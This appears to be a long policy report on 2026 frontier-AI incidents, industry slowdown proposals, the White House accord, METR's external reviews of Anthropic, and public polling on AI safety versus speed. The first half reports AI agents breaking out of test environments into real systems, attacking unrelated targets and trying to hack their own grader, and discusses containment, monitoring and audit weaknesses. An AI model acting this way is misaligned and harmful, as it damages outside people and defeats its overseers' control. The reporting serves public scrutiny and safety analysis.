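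Liu's other proposal is easier to adopt. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. Publishing them would reveal nothing about how to hack. The status is valuable because a partner can fix its software before attackers have a comparable model. Kahn cites press reports that the White House has already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos Preview, and notes that it did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5. The difference may have had a sound security reason, but without published criteria the companies left out can't tell whether it did.

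## Security incidents, calls to slow down and the White House accord, September to November 2026

In the summer of 2026, while federal agencies were finishing their secret testing framework, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models being tested had reached computer systems outside the test environment. The disclosures helped persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call in September for the whole industry to slow down. President Trump refused, citing the race with China, and at the end of the month he and six companies signed a voluntary accord.

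### How the incidents became known

In most of these cases, testers were measuring how well a model could hack, and the model acted on real systems instead of practice ones. The best-known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but the models' behaviour was more alarming. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

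| Incident | How it became known | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it, and outside investigators added details in August | July |
| Claude models gain access to outside systems in three tests | Anthropic searched its test records | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions on the live internet | UK AISI, which was running the test, published a report | 4 August |
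| A Meta model reaches beyond its test environment | Meta disclosed it | By 6 August |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to an outside system in January | Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR | 9 September |

The January incident shows the delay most clearly. The public learned of it about eight months later, mostly because nobody at Anthropic had noticed it. Anthropic published it within six weeks of finding it. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports starts at discovery, so even where such a deadline applies, a company can meet it without looking for incidents.

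Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company first missed the incident. An AI agent searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, but the search left out a set that should have been included. The gap came to light only when staff assembled records for METR, the evaluation group, to examine. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious. The wider search was thorough by volume, but it relied on Claude to judge the conduct of earlier Claude models.

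The British case suggests that government testing is not necessarily safer. UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice for hacking tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the practice. It also published its own account of the failure, which the secret American framework does not require anyone to do.

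Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed over time. In all four, an outside partner had built the test, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and a configuration error connected it to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who pointed to a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from that position in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, which attributed the incidents to poor security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The British test supports the later explanation, because its internet connection was deliberate.

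The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, better tests would not have been enough, because the company did not act on information it already had.

### OpenAI's pause and the resignations

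On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). On 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed work on 1 October. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Anthropic also reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

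OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release, the company requires a review and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough.

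OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of the 93 days by which the best open-weight Chinese model trailed the frontier in early December. That is a modest delay in return for closing a hole in the barriers around a company's strongest models. The pause was also stricter than any of the delays that Sacks and Trump had objected to in May, because it stopped the research itself. But no law required it, and OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

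Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In a leaked prospectus for its own share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

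Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported his resignation. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

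On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Departures on principle get public attention and may deprive a company of people it needs. But they also remove the insiders that outside scrutiny depends on. California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess catastrophic risks, and those rules do little good if nobody with serious doubts still holds such a job.

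### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a personal worry and did not explain how he arrived at the timeframe or the damage figure.

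Amodei thinks the pause some researchers proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that now matter. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study how those faults arise. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

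The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether it follows its own safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
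2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and to verify that everyone complies.

China matters most in the last step, which makes the plan worldwide. According to Gao's summary of the essay, Amodei warned that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States held back expecting China to do the same, and China did not. Any agreement would therefore need strict verification. In the near term, he wanted a slowdown that would preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. In an interview broadcast the next day, he said that everyone should eventually agree on a speed limit, but that he did not know whether this was possible.

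Without China's participation, American companies could slow down only as far as their lead allowed if they wanted to preserve it. Estimates of that lead range from about three months, based on Raschka's comparison of open-weight models with the frontier, to the six to nine months that Sacks gave in June. The plan would therefore gain months, whereas Amodei hopes for a year or two. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, since part of their progress comes from American models, but nobody has measured how much.

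Amodei proposes widening the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged the American government to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. The 2013 race model supports this up to a point, because the leader in it can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the hostility between the rivals. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the level is 0.4. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise hostility to 0.75, the level is still 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why controls that anger the rival may add less safety than they seem to.

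Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". The warning doesn't specify which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States would still control AI that was powerful enough to outweigh all of those. These questions are at least as hard to answer for people who reject any slowdown, because their whole case rests on the value of the lead.

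Sacks raised a different objection, that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really considered their models dangerous. He said giving up some performance for reliability would be good business. OpenAI's pause a week later partly proved him right. But a company that slows down alone for long puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors, which is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. Gao reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all said they agreed that AI needed some slowing or oversight.

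Anthropic itself uses a version of the competitive argument. Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment the company made after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded to Calvin that this could have been handled better, but he defended the idea. Anthropic tries to raise standards by example, and in his experience this works far better when the company is at the frontier. He is probably partly right, since buyers and competitors watch a leader more closely. But a company can give the same reason for never falling behind, however dangerous the pace becomes. Calvin also complains that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

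### Trump's refusal and Beijing's response

Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared. According to Gao, he said that the United States was ahead of China, that whoever won AI would win, and that he wanted to keep the lead. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

That criticism applies much more to a slowdown by the United States alone than to Amodei's plan, which would keep America ahead. Amodei and Trump disagree mainly about whether to give up some of that lead for safety. Amodei would, while Trump treats any reduction as a loss. Trump's refusal still damages the plan, because American companies need the government's support for some of the coordination in the second step, and only governments can negotiate the third step.

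In China's official response, the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...". The state-run Global Times carried the remark on 14 September. Stan observes that the ministry treated one executive's private essay as if the American government had adopted it, although the president had just rejected its main proposal. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, had said on 11 September that China wanted AI to develop for good and opposed attacks on the country. She cannot have been responding to the essay, which appeared the next day, although some coverage placed her remark beside it.

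The Global Times also interviewed three researchers, who gave their own views. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while seeking to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

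As Xiang pointed out, Amodei wants an agreement with China while asking his own government to hold China back. Beijing has reason to doubt that such an agreement would be fair. Rivals have negotiated under such conditions before, and neither the ministry nor the researchers ruled out talks in their comments. Beijing continued to back a UN-led framework.

### The four layers of the White House accord

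On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he now prefers to artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign, and no Chinese company took part.

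Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Suppose the company behind Alder, the example model from the first section, had signed.

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what Alder can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that Alder does not break into other systems.
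- **An internal checking team.** A separate group confirms that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes the faults.
- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

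The accord is better designed than the promises of 2023, which only committed companies to test models before public release. It also covers training and deals directly with models that break into outside systems, as happened in this year's tests. An auditor who checks whether Alder's controls work does more than the auditors Illinois will require from 2028, who will check whether a company followed its own framework. Reporting to independent directors also lets the safety staff bypass a manager who wants to launch on time.

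The accord has no penalties and sets no deadlines, so the company behind Alder could take years to appoint an auditor. It doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so the auditor's report could stay with the board. Its four layers contain nothing like the 2024 Seoul promise to hold back a model that was too risky. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the accord adds no legal duties and leaves the voluntary government testing under Order 14409 unchanged.

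Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". A Newsweek commentary, summarised by Newsroom America, argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI.

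The supporters' best argument is that the accord could build the trust between competitors that Askell and colleagues considered so important, since the leading American developers have now all signed the same list. But the accord gives each developer little evidence about the others. Without published audits, Google can't tell whether xAI has a working checking team, so it has little more reason to trust xAI than it did before.

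The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The most visible progress since then has come from individual companies, and much of it began before the accord. OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews fit the accord's internal layers, but the company had already said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules. Seventeen days before it signed, Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators.

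### METR's review of Anthropic as a test of external review

In August Anthropic had published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long report on the risks from its models as they stood in July. It covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system that the company called Model 2, so in this case, at least, an outside review could cover a model before its public release. The report based its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, on eight claims. Among them were that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company were wrong. The report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was low.

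METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the broader access that Amodei's plan promised. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any passage but did neither, and its comments led only to small changes.

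Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly for a different reason. They gave most weight to the limits on what the models could do, and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

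The outside reviewers had modest access and reached the same verdict as the company, but their review still gave the public important information. If the models were safe mostly because they were not yet capable enough to do great harm, each improvement in capability weakens that reassurance. Competition pushes companies to make those improvements, and Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly as models grow. Safeguards would then have to keep the models safe, and the reviewers trusted that part of the argument less.

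METR had much better access for a second assessment, published on 5 November, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company shared extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and it had updated the one for automated AI research since its previous risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

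The public saw much less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

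The reason for withholding the evidence has some merit. Details of how a company uses AI to speed up research could help rivals do the same, and a faster race is part of what the assessment was meant to guard against. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. Evidence this ambiguous benefits from more readers. A regulator could read it without exposing it to competitors, but California's law gives officials no right to inspect it.

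*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has, whereas the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent act for the state.

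The October review publicly criticised Anthropic's methods, which partly answers the charge that reviewers are too close to the company. It does not address their lack of authority, since Anthropic could have vetoed the review and no one can make the company act on the findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's governance, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so.

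Cotra's more basic concern about auditing is that an auditor needs a clear claim to check and an agreed way to check it, and neither exists yet for loss of control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can work out what a sound standard would be. Companies in a race are less willing to release this evidence than anything else, but publishing it seems right for an unexplained risk, since an auditor's private judgement can't be much better than the science behind it.

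### Staff warnings about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), both companies hold models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

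OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back. Neither company disputed in its reply that the models exist. The report does not include a count of the worried employees, so it can't establish how common their view is. It is consistent, however, with what OpenAI had said about its September pause and with METR's earlier findings about Anthropic's safeguards.

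Anthropic's point about internal use is a good one. Withholding a hard-to-control model from customers does not make it easier to control, and inside the company it may help to build its successor. Keeping it internal would protect the public from misuse but leave the danger of losing control largely unchanged. The company would also keep the competitive benefit of faster research while giving outsiders less to examine. California's release report and the full model report under the EU's Code are both required only when a model is released. A company that never released its strongest model would have to give California little more than confidential summaries of whatever risk assessments it had chosen to make.

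## How the public weighs speed against risk, 2024 to 2026

In polls, large majorities of Americans say they want safety rules for AI, and most also say they want the United States to lead the world in it. These goals conflict if strict testing would hand the lead to China, as some argue. The share of people who would give up some of one for the other depends heavily on how the question is worded and, to a lesser degree, on party.

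*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup poll in which 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In September 2026, however, Politico found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk from AI. Gallup's question had not mentioned falling behind. In the Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

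### Support for rules when the question names no rival

People choose safety most readily when it appears to have no downside. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll taken in the week that Politico published its results, found that 76% of likely voters prioritised safety and 12% innovation. In May, Fox News had found that 80% of voters wanted regulation to prioritise protecting the public, while 19% wanted it to prioritise promoting innovation (Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Neither question specified how much innovation people would lose.

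Questions about the pace of development have a similar weakness, because the answers show unease about the pace but not what people would sacrifice for a slower one. In a poll by the research centre AP-NORC in late September, after a summer in which AI models had broken into outside systems, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

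In June, eight days after Trump signed an order for voluntary testing, the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates caution, asked likely voters whether testing should be voluntary or compulsory. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) records that 65% would require companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, and 22% would let companies volunteer. The question did not mention delay or China, although earlier questions in the survey had raised the risks of red tape and slower innovation. It also did not specify what would happen to a model that did badly. The result is good evidence that voters support compulsory testing, but weak evidence that they support giving the government power to block a release.

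Gallup's question did state a trade-off, which makes its 80% more impressive. But it was worded as "maintaining" rules, as if strong ones already existed, and it combined AI safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking mainly about privacy. Vigers and Lall also note that the poll did not cover which rules people wanted to keep. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both the rules and the lead, which are compatible because a country can slow down and still be ahead.

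### Support for rules when the lead is at stake

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but they differ in how strongly they want it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the same share would rate their concern at 6 or higher if China led. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, while another 34% called it somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to the figures from RAND and Gallup. The majority in RAND's headline includes people whose support is mild.

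AP-NORC asked adults to rate the importance of several goals on the same scale. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). People could rate both goals highly, so the gap doesn't show which they would choose if the goals conflicted.

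Some pollsters mention China only as a reason for speed. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to managing AI's risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and about 2 in 10 chose rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The result was almost the same in May, when the Fox question named no rival. This suggests that naming China has little effect by itself, although the two questions differ in other ways. The December question did not say that a careful country would lose its lead.

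The wording of a June 2024 AI Policy Institute survey, reported by TIME, favored caution. 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose a careful approach, described as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, over moving as fast as possible. In another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by imposing safety restrictions and tests, while 23% preferred to outpace China. Respondents could choose caution in both questions without accepting a Chinese lead, since the cautious option in the second assumed that the United States could control what everyone else built.

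In April 2026, Change Research asked voters about stricter AI rules that might cede the American lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still wanted the rules. Even on those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, most voters had also preferred stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, while supporting efforts to slow China's AI development.

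A May 2026 question from Politico is the most balanced, because each option had a downside. Respondents chose whether to prioritise making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, or developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), 2024 Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of the other Trump voters chose safety.

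The table compares the main American questions. Unless it gives a separate sponsor, the organisation named conducted the survey on its own account.

| Survey and sponsor | Sample | What people were asked | China named? | Cost of caution stated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Careful, controlled approach or being first | No | No | 75% of each party for care |
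| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | Importance of US leadership, from 0 to 10 | In a separate question | No | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Gallup for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules or develop as fast as possible | No | Yes, slower development | 80% to 9% for rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful approach or rapid development | Yes, as a reason for speed | No | About 80% to 20% for care |
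| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules or keeping the lead | Yes | Yes, possibly losing the lead | Majority for rules |
| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters | Safe and regulated, or fast enough to beat China | Yes | Yes, China develops faster | MAGA voters 42% to 42%; 54% of others for safety |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public or promote innovation | No | No | 80% to 19% for protection |
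| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review | No | No | 65% to 22% for required |
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Importance of US leadership | No | No | 43% extremely or very important |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026, sponsor unnamed | 1,007 likely voters | Safety or innovation | No | No | 76% to 12% for safety |
| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Whether slowing down is acceptable | Reported in terms of China and other countries | Yes, possibly falling behind | Split |
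| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | Pace of AI development | – | – | Slow it but don't stop it |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | No | No | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

### How much comes from wording, party and age

The wording of the question seems to matter more than party in these polls. In *Trump and AI*, which mentioned no downside to safety, 73% of Republicans chose it. When Politico paired the safe option with faster Chinese development, 54% of non-MAGA Trump voters and 42% of MAGA Trump voters chose it, which is 19 and 31 percentage points lower. Democrats in *Trump and AI* were only 7 points more likely than Republicans to choose safety. The comparison is rough because the groups don't match exactly and the polls were four months apart.

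Party differences are usually small when the question is about rules alone. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats favoured mandatory review by 70% to 19% and Republicans by 62% to 24%. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping rules. The administration's attempt to override state laws is unpopular in both parties, since only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would bar states from regulating AI.

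The parties differ more about the importance of American leadership in AI and about whether the government has done enough to regulate it. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a university institute, found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Answers to the Annenberg question partly reflect opinions of Trump, so they probably exaggerate the disagreement about regulation. Even so, a small majority of Republicans wanted his administration to do more.

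Older people tend to worry more about AI and also care more about leading in it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Only 50% of the younger group supported required review. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over placed high importance on American leadership in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30.

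Mentioning China may change which age group seems more cautious. In the Fox poll of May 2026, which named no rival, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. In the December poll, which described rapid development as a way to stay ahead of China, younger voters were more likely than older ones to favour the careful approach. For many older voters, protecting the public conflicts with staying ahead of China, whereas younger voters give up less that they value when they choose caution.

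The answers people gave in Politico's September poll can be rational. A respondent might see a real possibility of extinction but think it unlikely, or think it quite likely but doubt that an American slowdown would prevent it, because China could build the dangerous system instead. In the race models, slowing only the leader can make a disaster more likely. A question about both countries slowing down under checks would separate people who reject caution from those who reject the United States acting alone.

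Support for domestic AI rules doesn't necessarily extend to international ones. The AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, in a question that included the objection that "adversaries like China" would continue without restrictions. Respondents favored cooperation 55% to 26%, and Republicans favored it 49% to 33%. But Fox News found voters almost evenly divided, 51% to 49%, on whether to coordinate regulation with other countries or act independently, and about 6 in 10 Republicans preferred to act independently.

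### Experiments on the mention of China

Separate polls can't isolate the effect of a single phrase, because their samples, dates and answer options also differ. The clearest test would ask half the respondents Gallup's question and the other half the same question with an added statement that the rules would let China take the lead. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people twice about the pace of AI development. At first, 66% wanted policies that limited rapid development and 19% wanted policies that allowed it. After the pollsters raised the possibility that the Chinese Communist Party would lead the world in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, reducing the lead for limits from 47 points to 17.

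That is probably the best estimate of how much the competitive argument can change opinion in an interview, but it may overstate the effect. Between the two questions, people heard about only one of the two dangers, and some may have changed their answers because the pollsters seemed to expect it. The survey had no randomly chosen control group that answered twice without hearing about China. It also found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, which suggests many people would also doubt a joint slowdown.

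An earlier randomised experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested different messages about an AI arms race between the United States and China. Most barely changed people's views. The exception, a warning about the dangers of such a race, led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The experiment compared arguments about the rivalry, so it can't show how people respond when a pollster doesn't mention China. But it suggests that talk of a race can also make people more cautious, depending on which danger it emphasises.

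*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an experiment that reminded some Chinese internet users, chosen at random, of the technological conflict with the United States, including competition over AI. The reminders made people more willing to share their data. This fits the idea that people accept more personal risk when they think about a national contest, though giving up privacy is different from giving up safety tests.

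### Opinion outside the United States

The best international evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied independently, so Lundgren and Tallberg could measure each one's effect on people's choices.

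Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly 56% to 44%. In many pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people probably chose safety in around 60% of the pairs in which the aims differed. This preference is clear but much milder than in the American polls that ask only about safety and speed. People in this experiment had other features to consider, and they had to choose a proposal even if they were unsure.

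The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Support for regulating AI was still among the highest in China, where respondents preferred government control to self-regulation and national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international ones.

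The survey of China is reasonably sound, with quotas for age, gender and education, but respondents may be careful about criticising official policy even in an anonymous questionnaire. The experiment also did not cover frontier models or a possible loss of the lead. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation, conflicts with what Americans want. Their evidence supports this for the general aim of policy, but they didn't test the administration's main justification, competition with China.

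*Survey*, a smaller study of students at elite Chinese universities, also found support for regulation. About a year after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, 85.3% of the students agreed that their government should regulate AI, and 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. They ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction among the dangers listed, below nuclear war and pandemics. The students may go on to influential jobs, but they don't represent the Chinese public, and they answered well before the incidents of 2026.

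### Sponsors, knowledge and priorities

Several poll sponsors had a stake in the answers. The AI Policy Institute's report describes most of its policy questions as pairing each option with its strongest objection, but the question about whether review should be required or voluntary contained no objection. A chart in the report is headed "every oversight measure tested clears 65%" among Republicans, although in the same survey 62% of Republicans chose required review and 61% chose government-led safety standards. Both are majorities, but the heading makes Republican support look more uniform than it is.

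A coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens sponsored another poll, which found AI guardrails more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, 2026). But sponsorship doesn't explain the overall pattern. Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to keep the United States ahead in technology, found one of the largest majorities for rules. AP-NORC and Annenberg, which have no obvious stake, also found widespread concern. Sponsorship is more likely to affect the size of a majority than whether one exists.

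Low public knowledge is harder to correct for. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that just under half of Americans could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately judge its ability to act to avoid shutdown. Both abilities are among those that most worry the experts who want more testing.

Many people also misjudge who is ahead. Leading Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, but in Pew's June survey 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were not sure. Many respondents who are asked about losing the lead therefore don't think the United States has one.

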